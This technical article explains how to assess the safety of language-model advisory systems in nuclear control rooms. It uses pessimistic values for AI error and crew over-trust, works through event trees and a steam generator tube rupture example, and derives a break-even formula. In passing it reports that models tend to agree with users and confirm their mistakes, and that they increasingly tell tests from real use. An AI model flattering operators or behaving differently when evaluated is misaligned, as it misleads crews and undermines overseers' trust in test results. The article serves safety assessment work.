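# Pessimistic estimates of AI reliability and human over-trust in the safety assessment of advisory systems

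## What has to be assessed, and which numbers are missing

An advisory system is a computer system that recommends or informs while a human makes the decision and carries out the action. Doctors, pilots and plant operators have used such systems for decades. The newer ones run on large language models, which can offer a diagnosis or a plan in ordinary sentences. Assessing the safety of an advisory system means estimating how often the person and the system together will get something wrong. This requires knowing how often the advice is wrong and how often people err when the advice is wrong. For most of the new systems, both numbers are missing. One option is to assume pessimistic values for both and check whether people would still do better with the system than without it. A researcher has explicitly proposed this for nuclear control rooms.

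The steam generator tubes in a pressurised water reactor separate the radioactive coolant from the clean water that becomes steam for the turbine. If a tube breaks, coolant leaks into the clean water. The crew see abnormal radiation readings and water levels among any other alarms the event has set off. They have little time to distinguish a tube rupture from a milder disturbance and move to the right procedure. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) breaks this diagnosis down as a worked example. Michael Hildebrandt works at the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Norway, which runs simulator studies of control room crews.

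A language model could read the same alarms and instruments as the crew and show a likely cause on a separate screen. The crew would still decide and act, and the model would not operate any equipment. It might identify the rupture while the crew are still trying to interpret a level indicator, but it might also wrongly name a harmless cause, and if the crew agreed, they would open the wrong procedure. Kang writes in *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs* that uncritical acceptance can lead to misdiagnosis, entry into incorrect procedures and the omission of essential safety actions. Research on diagnostic models has mostly focused on accuracy. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, find little discussion of how to present the results to operators.

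### How a safety assessment counts human error

Nuclear engineers calculate the likelihood of accidents using probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which Americans call probabilistic risk assessment. The analyst starts from an event such as the tube rupture and draws an event tree, which branches according to whether each successive safeguard works or fails. The analyst then uses fault trees to trace a safeguard's failure back to its components. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the likelihood of the outcome at its end. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reduces PSA to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are.

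At some branchings the safeguard is a person, and the probability of failure comes from human reliability analysis (HRA). The basic quantity in HRA is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails a defined task in a defined situation, for example that a crew fails to identify the rupture in the time available.

Analysts adjust an HEP for performance shaping factors (PSFs), the conditions that raise or lower it. The usual PSFs are available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, interface design, fitness for duty and the organisation's way of working. In SPAR-H, an established HRA method, PSFs are multipliers. If a crew misses a diagnosis once in a hundred times under ordinary conditions, and time pressure has a multiplier of ten, the HEP becomes one in ten.

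An advisory system introduces automation bias, a kind of error missing from the usual list. Automation bias, or over-trust, is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves, even against other available evidence. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, nobody goes back to the radiation monitors because no leak appears on the screen. In a commission error, people act on wrong advice even though the instruments in front of them contradict it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) attributes both errors to people letting automation replace their own search for information. The paper is about reviewers who have months to assess safety documents, but its definitions also apply to a crew that has minutes.

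Hildebrandt expects language models to make over-trust worse, for reasons given in the Nuclear AI Wiki's *Automation Bias*. An invented answer sounds as authoritative as a correct one. The models tend to agree with their users, so they may confirm an operator's mistaken view. The confidence they express is also a poor guide to whether they are right. These are good reasons to worry, but an assessor cannot use them to work out what percentage of wrong suggestions a licensed crew would accept.

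### The proposal to assess with pessimistic values

The Nuclear AI Wiki, a public knowledge base that condenses six reports Hildebrandt wrote at IFE in 2026, briefly sets out the central argument on this subject, starting with the missing data. Decades of operating experience and human factors research support the conventional performance shaping factors (PSFs). For the new ones, such as the reliability of the advice and the operator's trust in it, Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* offers only illustrative values, based on expert judgement or on analogy with other fields. According to the summary of the fifth report, Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5*, there were no empirical data from any evaluation of AI in the nuclear domain as of April 2026.

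In a preliminary sensitivity analysis, Hildebrandt found that two of the missing values dominated the uncertainty in the PSA result: the probability that the AI's recommendation is correct, and the probability that the operator follows it without evaluating it independently. Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* concludes that an assessor should enter pessimistic values for both, then check whether the system still provides a net benefit, meaning fewer failures with it than without it.

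*PSA Integration* contains no figures for the sensitivity analysis, but simple arithmetic makes the finding believable. Let q be the AI error rate, the probability that the advice is wrong or missing when the crew need it, and let b be the probability that the crew fail when the advice is wrong. The probability of a failure that begins with bad advice is then q × b. Optimistic values might be q = 0.01 and b = 0.1, which give a probability of 0.001. Pessimistic values might be q = 0.2 and b = 1, which is total over-trust, and these give 0.2. The two results differ by a factor of 200, and no control room data yet exist to choose between them. Even a small disagreement about reliability matters, because lowering the estimate from 99 to 98 per cent doubles the expected number of occasions on which the crew receive bad advice.

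An assessor first uses pessimistic inputs of this kind as screening values, to decide whether a detailed estimate is worth making. If the system still comes out ahead, better data should widen its lead, provided the inputs really were pessimistic. If it does not, the case needs measurements, because falling short on pessimistic inputs does not show that the system does harm.

Hildebrandt holds that all three established methods examined in the fifth report need extending before they can represent a crew that works with AI advice. Andreas Bye, who manages the international Halden research programme at the same institute, IFE, is less sure. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests that AI may bring no failure modes that ordinary automation did not already have, and that methods that start from the human can still work. This dispute is about the form of the calculation, and an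 analyst who sides with Bye still has to estimate how often a crew will accept a wrong diagnosis.

Nothing published since April 2026 appears to supply that number. Kang's contribution to a July conference on PSA proposes that designers deliberately slow the crew's acceptance of AI conclusions, mainly by controlling when they appear, but its abstract reports no operator data. The draft programme for the Halden project's October meeting, IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025), lists simulator studies of computer-based procedures and of what happens when crews lose an overview display they rely on. None of the titles in it mentions crews receiving wrong AI advice. This is weak evidence, because a report whose title doesn't mention the subject may still contain useful results.

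The closest nuclear experiments are on conventional automation. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) ran three full-scope simulator studies with licensed crews to test whether people perform better when the automation shows what it is doing. Yage Yang and colleagues, in the May 2026 issue of *Nuclear Technology*, compared degrees of automation in a steam generator task. Researchers in aviation and medicine have run many direct experiments on over-trust, but their participants and tasks differ from those in nuclear plants.

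### Why advice has no failure record

An analyst can estimate a pump's failure rate from operating experience. Plants start the same model of pump thousands of times, staff notice when one fails to start, and each new pump behaves much like the last. Dividing failures by attempted starts gives a rate, with a margin of error that shrinks as the record grows. Hildebrandt notes that the reliability of AI advice does not come from operating experience in this way, because it varies with the task, the task's complexity and the reference material the system can draw on.

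Most plants never have a tube rupture, so a system installed tomorrow could run for decades and gather almost no record on the events that matter most. Its failures would also be harder to notice than a pump that does not start, because a wrong diagnosis looks like a right one until somebody checks it, and perhaps nobody ever will if the crew ignored it. Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on the next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes test scores a less reliable guide to performance in service.

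A failure record collected before an update may not describe the system in use afterwards. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested a model with 31 billion parameters on 697 questions from 14 exams that the NRC had set for human candidates. The pass mark was 80 per cent. As supplied, the model answered 51.94 per cent of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. After further training on about 3,600 worked questions, and with passages from engineering handbooks to consult, it answered 79.77 per cent correctly and passed 8. The best way of dividing the handbooks into passages also changed after the model was retrained.

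This examination is close to the best reliability evidence the field has, but it is far from enough to set a value for q. The model is small by current standards, and a larger one might well score higher. Hwang and colleagues chose it because it runs on one workstation with no network connection, which utilities often require. The exam's content is a more serious limit. The four-option exam questions cover reactor physics, components and thermodynamics, but leave out the site-specific rules, technical specifications and emergency operating procedures that a crew facing a tube rupture needs help with.

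### Best estimate, pessimistic value, bound

The examination helps distinguish some terms that assessors easily confuse. A best estimate is the value the evidence makes most likely. The retrained model got 141 of the 697 questions wrong, so the best estimate of its error rate on questions like these is 20 per cent.

A pessimistic value is worse than the best estimate because someone chose to make it so. An assessor who doubts that examination questions resemble a real emergency might enter 50 per cent. That may be sensible, but it is still a judgement, and the examination results do not rule out a true rate of 60 per cent in an emergency.

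A bound is a value that the true quantity is argued not to exceed (or not to fall below), and it is only as reliable as that argument. For the examination, a 95 per cent confidence interval around the score gives an upper bound of about 23 per cent on the error rate. The argument for that bound applies to further questions of the same sort but not to the control room, where 23 per cent would not be a bound on the error rate or an especially pessimistic estimate of it.

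No probability exceeds 1, so 1 is an upper bound that needs no data. An assessor can use it for over-trust, because b = 1 assumes that every piece of wrong advice ends in failure, and no crew can do worse than that. It is useless for the AI error rate, because q = 1 assumes that the advice is always wrong, which would rule out every system before the assessment began. The assessor needs a value of q below 1 and a reason to believe it, and this is most of the difficulty in Hildebrandt's proposal. *PSA Integration* calls the method a "bounding approach" and its inputs "conservative (pessimistic) values", as if the two were the same. A favourable result based on bounds holds as long as the arguments for those bounds hold, while one based on pessimistic values depends on someone's judgement of how bad things could be.

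### Two questions, and two meanings of caution

Bye and Hildebrandt also compare the risk against different standards. For Bye, analysts still have to use PSA to answer the question "how safe is it?", that is, to judge whether the risk with the system in place is low enough to accept. Bye contrasts the 94 per cent of correct answers that might satisfy an AI engineer with the failure rates, on the order of one in a million, that nuclear process control requires. Hildebrandt's screening assessment tests whether the risk is lower than it would be without the system. A system can meet one standard and fail the other. It might halve the errors of a badly overloaded crew but leave the plant's risk too high, or it might add slightly to a risk that stays far below the limit.

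Which assumption is cautious can also depend on the question. Let h be the unaided error rate, the probability that the crew fail without the advisory system. Setting h high raises the calculated risk wherever the outcome depends on the crew's own skill, which is cautious when assessing whether the risk is low enough. But when comparing crews with and without the system, a high h makes the unaided crews look worse and so favours the system. For example, if crews with the advice fail 3% of the time, the system reduces failures if h is 10% but increases them if h is 1%.

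## The stages of a screening assessment

Hildebrandt's proposal on the Nuclear AI Wiki to screen with pessimistic values is one sentence long and gives no procedure. An assessor can build one from the practice of nuclear analysts, who have long screened human errors with deliberately high values. The procedure has six stages: define the decision and the alternative without AI, fix the scope of the advice, list the situations in which wrong advice would look right, assign screening values, calculate, and then accept, refine or reject.

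Three guides cover most of what is needed. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (NUREG-1792, 2005) is the general one. *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (NUREG-1921, 2012), by the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utilities, deals with crews who have to shut a reactor down during a fire. It is the nearest precedent for AI advice, because the probabilities of those crews' errors also had to be estimated without direct data. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855 Revision 1, 2017), by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, explains how to handle what a PSA leaves uncertain.

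### The decision and the alternative

An assessment needs a decision with a clearly defined failure. "The crew have not entered the tube rupture procedure within 15 minutes of the first alarm" can be given a probability because an observer in a simulator could tell whether it happened, whereas "The crew handle a tube rupture badly" is too vague. The 15-minute limit is invented for this example, and a real one has to come from the plant being assessed. The NRC advises against borrowing times from another plant without justification, since the equipment, the plant's physical response and the walking distances may differ.

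The alternative is the same crew doing the same job without the AI, using the alarms, procedures and training they would otherwise have. If the project introduces a better alarm display along with the AI, the alternative should include that display too, so that its benefits aren't attributed to the AI.

The unaided error rate, h, will usually come from the plant's existing PSA, which is the first place the comparison can go wrong. The NRC recommends that analysts who use an existing PSA to judge a plant change review its screening decisions. An earlier analyst may have judged the action that the AI would support to be unimportant and removed it. Or the number in the model may be a screening value, perhaps 0.1 for a crew that actually fails once in a hundred times, which would make the AI system look more helpful than it is.

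The assessor should finish this stage with a written definition of failure, a description of the alternative, and a value of h with its source. A reviewer should be suspicious of a report that gives a risk for the assisted crew without a risk to compare it with, or that cites "the existing PSA" for h without indicating whether the figure is based on a detailed analysis.

### The scope of the advice, and what can be dropped early

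In Nuclear AI Wiki's *Graded Autonomy Tiers*, Hildebrandt sorts the uses of AI in nuclear operations into three tiers. In Tier 1, passive display, the AI formats data, plots trends or summarises readings, and the operator interprets them. In Tier 2, the AI recommends actions during normal operation. In Tier 3, it recommends actions in abnormal conditions and emergencies, so the tube rupture falls in this tier.

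Each tier adds requirements to those of the tier below. A Tier 1 display must meet the NRC's guidelines for interface design, and the plant's owner must confirm that the change does not need the regulator's prior approval. For Tier 2, Hildebrandt adds compliance with the NRC's model for human factors engineering programmes, different underlying models for the advisory agents, and an HRA that accounts for the AI's influence on decisions. Tier 3 also requires an analysis showing that the system's parts reason independently, a human checkpoint before any safety-significant recommendation, and a programme to maintain operators' skills.

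An assessor should drop a use only if the PSA takes no credit for the AI's output and a wrong or missing output would not change any action that the PSA relies on. Tier 1 uses are the obvious ones to drop early, since HRA first appears at Tier 2. One example is a trend plot of the steam generator's water level, displayed beside a qualified instrument that gives the same reading. Nobody claims that the plot makes the plant safer, and the crew can see the level without it. However, the Tier 1 label alone does not justify dropping a use. A language model's summary of forty alarms is also passive display, but if it leaves out the radiation alarm and the crew read it instead of the alarm list, the result is an omission error, even though the AI recommended nothing.

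Some Tier 2 uses pass this test as well. Advice given during normal operation can do harm long before an accident, for example by leading someone to leave a valve in the wrong position or an instrument out of calibration. The NRC lets analysts drop such errors if something else would reliably reveal or undo them, such as a functional test after the work, an independent check against a written list, or an automatic signal that moves the valve back. An AI that helps plan maintenance on a single pump could be screened out on those grounds. The exception is an action that affects several redundant items at once. A system that gives every technician the same wrong setting could disable all the channels of a safety instrument together, so that use stays in the assessment, as does everything in Tier 3.

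Drouin and colleagues follow a similar order for anything missing from a PSA. They screen it qualitatively, then numerically, and then judge the significance of whatever remains outside the model. The NRC also advises recording what the analyst dropped, because a later change to the plant may make it matter again.

This stage produces a list of permitted tasks and plant conditions, along with the model version, the reference material it draws on, and the uses dropped and why. The list should also explain how the plant will enforce the limits. If the plant approves a system only for normal operation but leaves its screen on during an emergency, the crew will probably look at it, so the assessor has to treat it as Tier 3. Hildebrandt's whole framework, in Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 3*, assumes that the AI performs no protection functions and sends nothing to the logic that triggers them. If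 an assessor has not fixed the scope, evidence from one task tends to be used to support another, such as exam results on reactor theory being used to support advice on emergency procedures.

### Situations in which wrong advice would look right

Suppose a system is wrong one time in twenty, and most of its wrong suggestions are so odd that any operator would dismiss them. The dangerous ones are the few that fit what the operator can see. An average error rate doesn't separate these from the rest, so the assessor has to look for them separately.

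PSA analysts have traditionally concentrated on omissions, where people fail to do something the procedures require. Many thought there were too many possible wrong actions to manage. But at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off the cooling water they were injecting into the reactor because they wrongly believed the system was full. According to the NRC, reviews of serious accidents show that the conditions for such errors may be rare, but that people in those conditions can be very likely to err. For an advisory system, this supports setting b close to 1 in the dangerous situations, even if crews reject most wrong advice elsewhere.

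When a plant makes a change, the NRC wants analysts to look, at a minimum, for harmful actions that a crew might take on the basis of a single indication, with no second way to check the plant's true state. Indications that look separate may share a pressure transmitter or a power supply. An AI makes this problem worse if it uses the same instruments as the crew. When a faulty transmitter feeds both the display and the model, the reading and the diagnosis agree, and the crew may mistake the diagnosis for independent confirmation. The NRC also tells analysts to look for procedures with vague criteria, loops of steps with no clear exit, dilemmas without guidance, and steps that depend on memory or manual calculation. A crew stuck at such a step has good reason to welcome a confident suggestion from an AI.

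Hildebrandt names three new human failures in Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis*. Operators may follow wrong advice, override right advice, or accept invented information as fact. Accepting invented information will often lead to following wrong advice, so an assessor who lists both may count one failure twice. The list also needs a separate entry for cases where the system fails to report a problem. The crew then has no advice to follow or override, but may miss the problem because they were relying on the system.

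Finding these situations takes several kinds of knowledge. PSA modellers used to give an HRA specialist a list of human actions and get back a list of probabilities, but the NRC no longer considers this good practice. It wants modellers, human factors specialists, engineers, operators and trainers to work together, talk through scenarios and watch simulator exercises. For an AI system, the team also needs someone who knows how the model tends to fail. The team should not assume that the crew will keep cross-checking as they do now. Stein cites evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear work that experts verify less and consider fewer explanations even when the automation is highly accurate.

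Hildebrandt would begin the search with ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), an HRA method for finding "error-forcing contexts", the circumstances that push people towards a wrong action. Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* lists it as the first of three methods to use in order. The analyst next uses IDHEAS-ECA to work out how people fail in the situations found. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes this method, which NRC staff developed. The method breaks a task into mental functions such as detection, understanding, decision-making and teamwork. Hildebrandt places the new failures under these functions, for instance automation bias under decision-making and alert fatigue under detection. SPAR-H comes last and uses multipliers to calculate the HEP.

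This order suits a full analysis, but a screening assessment can do less. With b set to 1, how the crew fail does not affect the result, so IDHEAS-ECA becomes useful only later, if the assessor wants to defend a lower value. The ATHEANA search has to be done during screening, because the assessor cannot choose a sensible AI error rate without knowing which situations it has to cover. EPRI and the NRC class ATHEANA as a detailed method, but screening needs only the search, and the NRC notes that analysts can reduce the effort substantially by concentrating on weaknesses around the plant's critical functions.

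For each situation on the finished list, the assessor should describe the wrong advice the system might give, why it would look right, and the reading or check that would expose it. Otherwise, the assessment will contain a single event labelled "AI advice wrong", with the same probability in every situation.

### Assigning screening values

The NRC accepts screening values on two conditions. Each value must clearly overestimate the probability that a detailed assessment would give. The analyst must also make pessimistic assumptions about dependence, which is how much one error raises the probability of the next.

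The NRC also sets minimum values. For actions before an accident begins, such as restoring a valve after maintenance, a single screening value should be at least 0.01, and the joint probability of several errors should be at least 0.005. After an accident begins, the minimums rise to 0.1 for one action and 0.05 for several together. The 0.1 minimum is absolute in the NRC's summary table, but in the main text it applies "generally", with a note that 0.5 is also often appropriate. Roughly, the lower minimums fit advice on maintenance and testing, and the higher ones fit Tier 3 advice in an emergency.

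These floors are for human errors, so they do not help with q. They also come from assessments of whether a plant's risk is low enough, and they can distort a comparison of risk with and without the advisory system. Let a be the probability that the crew fail even when the advice is right. If an assessor sets both h and a at the floor of 0.1, and b at 1, right advice brings no improvement and wrong advice always ends in failure, so the system appears harmful however rarely it is wrong. With b at 1, the system can show a benefit only if a is lower than h, and setting both at the floor hides any such difference. It makes more sense to estimate h and a in detail from the start and use pessimistic values only for q and b.

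The fire guidelines help more with b. EPRI and NRC offer three ways to estimate the probability of an error: screening, scoping and detailed analysis. Each takes more work than the one before and usually gives a lower probability. An analyst may go straight to any of them, but must first check that the action is feasible, with enough time, staff, cues, training and working equipment. For screening, the analyst then picks a value from a short table.

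| Action during a fire | Needed within the first hour | Needed later |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the ordinary PSA, with minor effects from the fire | 10 times the existing HEP | The existing HEP |
| The same, but with false signals or unwanted equipment movements in one safety train | 0.1 or 10 times the existing HEP, whichever is greater | 0.1 or 10 times the existing HEP, whichever is smaller |
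| New, or substantially changed by the fire | 1 | 0.1 or 10 times the existing HEP, whichever is smaller |
| Leaving the control room and shutting down from elsewhere | 1, or 0.1 after a qualitative analysis | 1, or 0.1 after a qualitative analysis |

The values for later actions apply only once the fire's effects have settled. EPRI and NRC chose the screening values mainly from experience with the ranges that HRA analysts had traditionally used, and they acknowledge that the values have no direct empirical basis. The values below 1 are therefore pessimistic judgements rather than bounds.

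For the false signals in the table, an analyst may use a value as low as 0.1 in the first hour. EPRI and NRC allow this because they expect the crew to detect the signals quickly, not to be confused by them, and to have one unaffected set of safety equipment left. Wrong AI advice resembles these signals, but it does not fit this description when it looks right. A crew with minutes to diagnose a tube rupture and a plausible wrong answer on the screen is closer to people facing a new action in the first hour, for which the value is 1.

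The assessor should produce a list of every value, its source, and the direction in which it is pessimistic. Signs that nobody did this work include round numbers without reasons, an emergency value below 0.1 without a detailed assessment, and an h raised "to be conservative".

### Calculating the result

The assessor now works out the probability of failure with and without the system in each listed situation. The assessor then totals the results, weighting them by the demand profile, which is the mix of easy and hard situations in which the crew will use the system. The separate results still matter because a system that helps in a hundred minor disturbances but misleads the crew in one tube rupture could appear beneficial on a simple count of failures.

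The NRC requires a human error probability to cover both diagnosis and execution, so advice about the diagnosis can reduce only part of it. If a crew fail 5 times in 100, and in 2 of those failures they understand the problem but carry out the steps wrongly, the advice can prevent at most the other 3.

The assessor should run the calculation twice, once with the pessimistic values and once with the most favourable values that the evidence could support. The second run is needed to decide when to stop. The NRC's test for the written record works equally well here: a knowledgeable reviewer, given the same methods, data and assumptions, should be able to reproduce the analysis at least approximately and reach the same conclusion. The reviewer cannot do this if the assessment contains only a total.

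### Accept, refine or reject

If the system performs better than the alternative under the pessimistic values, the assessor can accept it for the scope assessed. If it performs worse even under the favourable values, the assessor should reject it. If the comparison depends on which values are used, the assessor has to get a better estimate of the value that most affects the result.

In the tube rupture example, the probability of a failure that begins with bad advice, q × b, was 0.2 on the pessimistic illustrative values and 0.001 on the optimistic ones. If the crew fail 5 per cent of the time unaided, 0.2 is far above their rate and 0.001 is well below it, so the case needs refining. If the task is easier and they fail only once in two thousand times unaided, even 0.001 is twice their rate, and the system should not be used.

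To find the dominant number, the assessor can change one value at a time. With q = 0.2 and b = 1, the product is 0.2. Lowering b to 0.1 reduces it to 0.02, and lowering q to 0.01 reduces it to 0.01. Either change would bring the product below 5 per cent, not counting the crew's errors when the advice is right. In a case like this, the assessor can reasonably start with whichever number is easier to measure.

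In the fire guidelines, analysts usually refine a screening value by scoping. The analyst works through a flowchart of questions about smoke, task complexity and the time available, and reads off a probability. The flowchart applies only if procedures, training and accessible equipment are in place. A key input is the time margin, which is the spare time as a percentage of the time required, so a crew with 30 minutes for a 15-minute task has a margin of 100 per cent. If the cues do not match the procedures, EPRI and NRC set the probability at 1 unless the analyst does a detailed analysis.

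One of the four scoping flowcharts covers false instrument readings, the closest the fire guidelines come to covering wrong advice. Nobody appears to have made an equivalent for AI, so an assessor who wants a lower b has to go straight from screening to detailed analysis. The time margin is still worth calculating, because there is little point in looking for reasons to lower b if the crew have no time to check a suggestion against the instruments.

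Besides better numbers, Drouin and colleagues include redefining the application, adding compensatory measures and monitoring performance as options. A utility could stop using a system in emergencies but keep it for normal operation. Alternatively, it could require operators to form their own assessment before they consult the AI, as Hildebrandt recommends in the Nuclear AI Wiki. After either change, the assessor has to return to an earlier stage. A narrower scope needs a new list of dangerous situations, and a rule about consulting the AI lowers b only if crews follow it under pressure.

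Drouin and colleagues group screening and bounding analyses under completeness uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from what a model leaves out. Decision-makers therefore need to know what the assessor dropped or simplified, as well as the final figure. Drouin and colleagues also have analysts identify any conservative bias in their modelling assumptions. In a comparison, analysts must also identify the direction of the bias.

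A pessimistic result does not justify a thin analysis. The NRC accepts a conservative treatment only when the analyst has done enough work to know that it is adequate. An assessor who sets b = 1, the most pessimistic value, still needs to study the crew, because b covers only the cases in which the advice is wrong. It does not include the time that a crew lose in reading correct advice, and it treats all failures as equal, although a confidently wrong diagnosis may lead to a worse accident than a late one. An assessor who has never watched a crew use the system could miss both problems.

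The assessor should write down the rule for accepting or rejecting before seeing the result. A reviewer can check the rule's date and look for values that became more favourable between drafts without new evidence. An assessor can have good reason to relax a value. When plants applied the original 2005 fire screening criteria, the probabilities for actions needed after the first hour turned out to be too high. EPRI and NRC lowered them in 2012, explained why, and left the first-hour values unchanged.

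## Modelling the advice and the human response

Without an advisory system, the event tree for a tube rupture needs only one branching for the diagnosis, based on whether the crew identify the rupture in time. If the crew have an advisory system, the outcome also depends on whether its advice is right and how they respond to it.

### Four paths

In *PSA Integration* on the Nuclear AI Wiki, Hildebrandt adds two branchings at each decision the AI can influence. The advice is right or wrong, and the operator follows or overrides it, which gives four paths.

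| Advice | Crew's response | Outcome according to Hildebrandt | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follow | Success | The crew make a mistake in the right procedure, or finish it too late |
| Right | Override | Potential error (under-trust) | The crew reach the right diagnosis by themselves |
| Wrong | Follow | Potential error (over-trust) | A later check reveals the mistake in time |
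| Wrong | Override | Success | The crew choose another wrong diagnosis, or find the right one too late |

Counting the last path as a success is optimistic. Suppose the model misdiagnoses a tube rupture as a feedwater fault, and an operator rejects the diagnosis because of a high radiation reading. The crew still have to find the real cause, with less time than they had before they read the advice.

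In Hildebrandt's tree, a crew who ignore the screen completely never fail when the advice is wrong, even though the same crew fail at the unaided rate, h, without the system.

The assessor can fix this by adding a final branching to every path, for whether the crew succeed. The error rate under wrong advice, b, then has two parts:

b = P(follow) × P(fail after following) + P(override) × P(fail after overriding)

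All four probabilities apply to occasions when the advice is wrong. If crews follow wrong advice 60 per cent of the time and always fail when they do, Hildebrandt's tree gives b = 0.6. If they also fail on a tenth of the occasions when they override it, b is 0.64, and if time is so short that they fail on half of those occasions, b is 0.8. The error rate under correct advice, a, can be split in the same way. It stays above zero even for a crew who accept all the advice, because they can still carry out the right procedure badly.

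The split makes no difference when b is set at 1, but it matters when someone uses an experiment to argue for a lower value. A study of how often people accepted wrong advice measures P(follow), which may be well below b.

### Missing advice

Hildebrandt's tree has no path for a system that displays nothing when it should have warned the crew. This case belongs with wrong advice, because q covers advice that is "wrong or missing when it is needed". The crew "follow" the silence if they take it to mean all is well and stop looking, which is an omission error. They override it if they find the problem from their own instruments.

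If the system has visibly crashed, the crew know they are on their own, and their failure rate should be close to h, or somewhat higher if they have lost practice. If it looks healthy but gives no warning, they have a reason to relax. An assessor with enough evidence can use a separate b for each kind of failure. Suppose the system gives a wrong diagnosis on 1 per cent of occasions, and the crew then fail 80 per cent of the time. On another 3 per cent it gives no warning, and they fail 20 per cent of the time. Wrong diagnoses then contribute 0.008 to the failure rate and missing warnings 0.006, so missing warnings cause over 40 per cent of these failures even though the crew cope with them far better.

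False alarms need a different event tree, because the tree for a tube rupture begins with a rupture and cannot represent the AI reporting a leak when the plant is healthy. A crew who act on that report could start a sequence of events that the PSA would otherwise leave out.

The words "omission" and "commission" can also cause confusion, because PSA analysts define them by what happens to the plant. In the NRC's user's guide to ATHEANA, an error of commission is an unsafe action that leaves the plant in a worse state, such as stopping safety injection pumps that are running. An error of omission is a failure to take a required action. Suppose a crew accept a wrong diagnosis and therefore never isolate the damaged steam generator. A psychologist studying automation bias would call this a commission error, because the crew acted on wrong advice, while a PSA analyst would call it an omission.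 The assessor should record which meaning applies, or the same failure may appear in the model twice.

### The error rate with the system

The advice is right on a share 1 − q of occasions, and the crew then fail with probability a. It is wrong or missing on a share q, and they then fail with probability b. The error rate with the system, E, is therefore

E = (1 − q)a + qb

The system reduces failures if E is below h. Rearranging gives the highest AI error rate at which it still does so:

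q < (h − a) / (b − a), for a < h < b

The numerator is the improvement from right advice, and the denominator is how much worse a crew does with wrong advice than with right advice. If a is as high as h, the numerator is zero, and no AI is reliable enough to help. If b were below h, crews would do better with wrong advice than with none, and any error rate would be tolerable.

Suppose h = 0.01 and a = 0.005, so right advice halves the crew's probability of failure. Under total over-trust (b = 1), the tolerable AI error rate is 0.005/0.995, or about 0.5 per cent. If the crew recover from half of the wrong advice (b = 0.5), it is 0.005/0.495, or about 1 per cent. These limits are low because the crew rarely fail even without advice. Right advice lowers the probability of failure by only 0.005, while wrong advice under total over-trust raises it by 0.99, so one piece of wrong advice cancels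 the benefit of 198 pieces of right advice.

When b is 1, the AI's error rate q must be below h, even if right advice makes failure impossible (a = 0). An assessor who assumes total over-trust therefore requires the AI to err less often than the crew do alone in the same situations. This rules out systems that are less accurate than the crew but still useful as a second opinion because they are right in some of the cases the crew get wrong.

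### Where the worst case lies

A small increase in a raises E by 1 − q times that amount, an increase in b by q times, and an increase in q by b − a times. As long as b is greater than a, E rises with all three inputs, so an assessor who has a range for each can find the highest possible E by taking the top of every range. For the comparison, the assessor uses the bottom of the range for h.

The rule fails if b is less than a. This could happen if wrong advice is absurd enough to prompt a careful check, while right advice is long enough to delay the crew. E would then fall as q rose, so the highest q would give the most favourable result. An assessor who finds this in the data should first check whether the data mix easy and hard situations.

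The inputs also affect each other. Crews probably check a system less as it becomes more reliable, so b can rise as q falls. If an update cuts q from 2 to 1 per cent but b rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the product q × b rises from 0.006 to 0.007, and an assessor who kept the old b would wrongly record an improvement. Using the top of every range is still safe, but only if the range for b covers how crews would behave at every value of q under consideration.

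Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", exploiting this link by giving operators good and bad advice in random order, so that they have to stay active. In the formula, this means deliberately raising q in the hope of lowering b. With h and a as above and q raised to 5 per cent, b would have to fall below 0.105, so the crew would have to recover from about nine in ten of the wrong suggestions just to do as well as they would without advice.

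Both h and a include the crew's mistakes in carrying out the procedure. Even if nobody knows the rate of these mistakes exactly, the assessor should use the same value for both, because a low rate for the unaided crew and a high one for the assisted crew would describe two different crews. The formula also applies to only one kind of situation at a time. Multiplying an average q by an average b across situations can understate the risk if the AI errs mostly where its errors are convincing.

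### An early model of when to ignore a decision aid

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) worked out this trade-off for expert systems in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper from the late 1980s that went online in 2013. They imagine a user who is right 60 per cent of the time alone and an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time. The user follows the aid on half of all occasions, regardless of whether it is right. On the other half, the user overrides it and, with less time left, is right only 40 per cent of the time. Together they are right on 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 55 per cent of occasions, which is worse than either alone.

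Their example fits the formula for E. The unaided error rate h is 0.4, and the aid's error rate q is 0.3. When the advice is right, the user overrides it half the time and then fails 60 per cent of the time, so a is 0.3. When the advice is wrong, the user follows it half the time and always fails, and overrides it half the time and fails 60 per cent of the time, so b is 0.8. The break-even condition gives a tolerable error rate of 20 per cent, which the aid exceeds.

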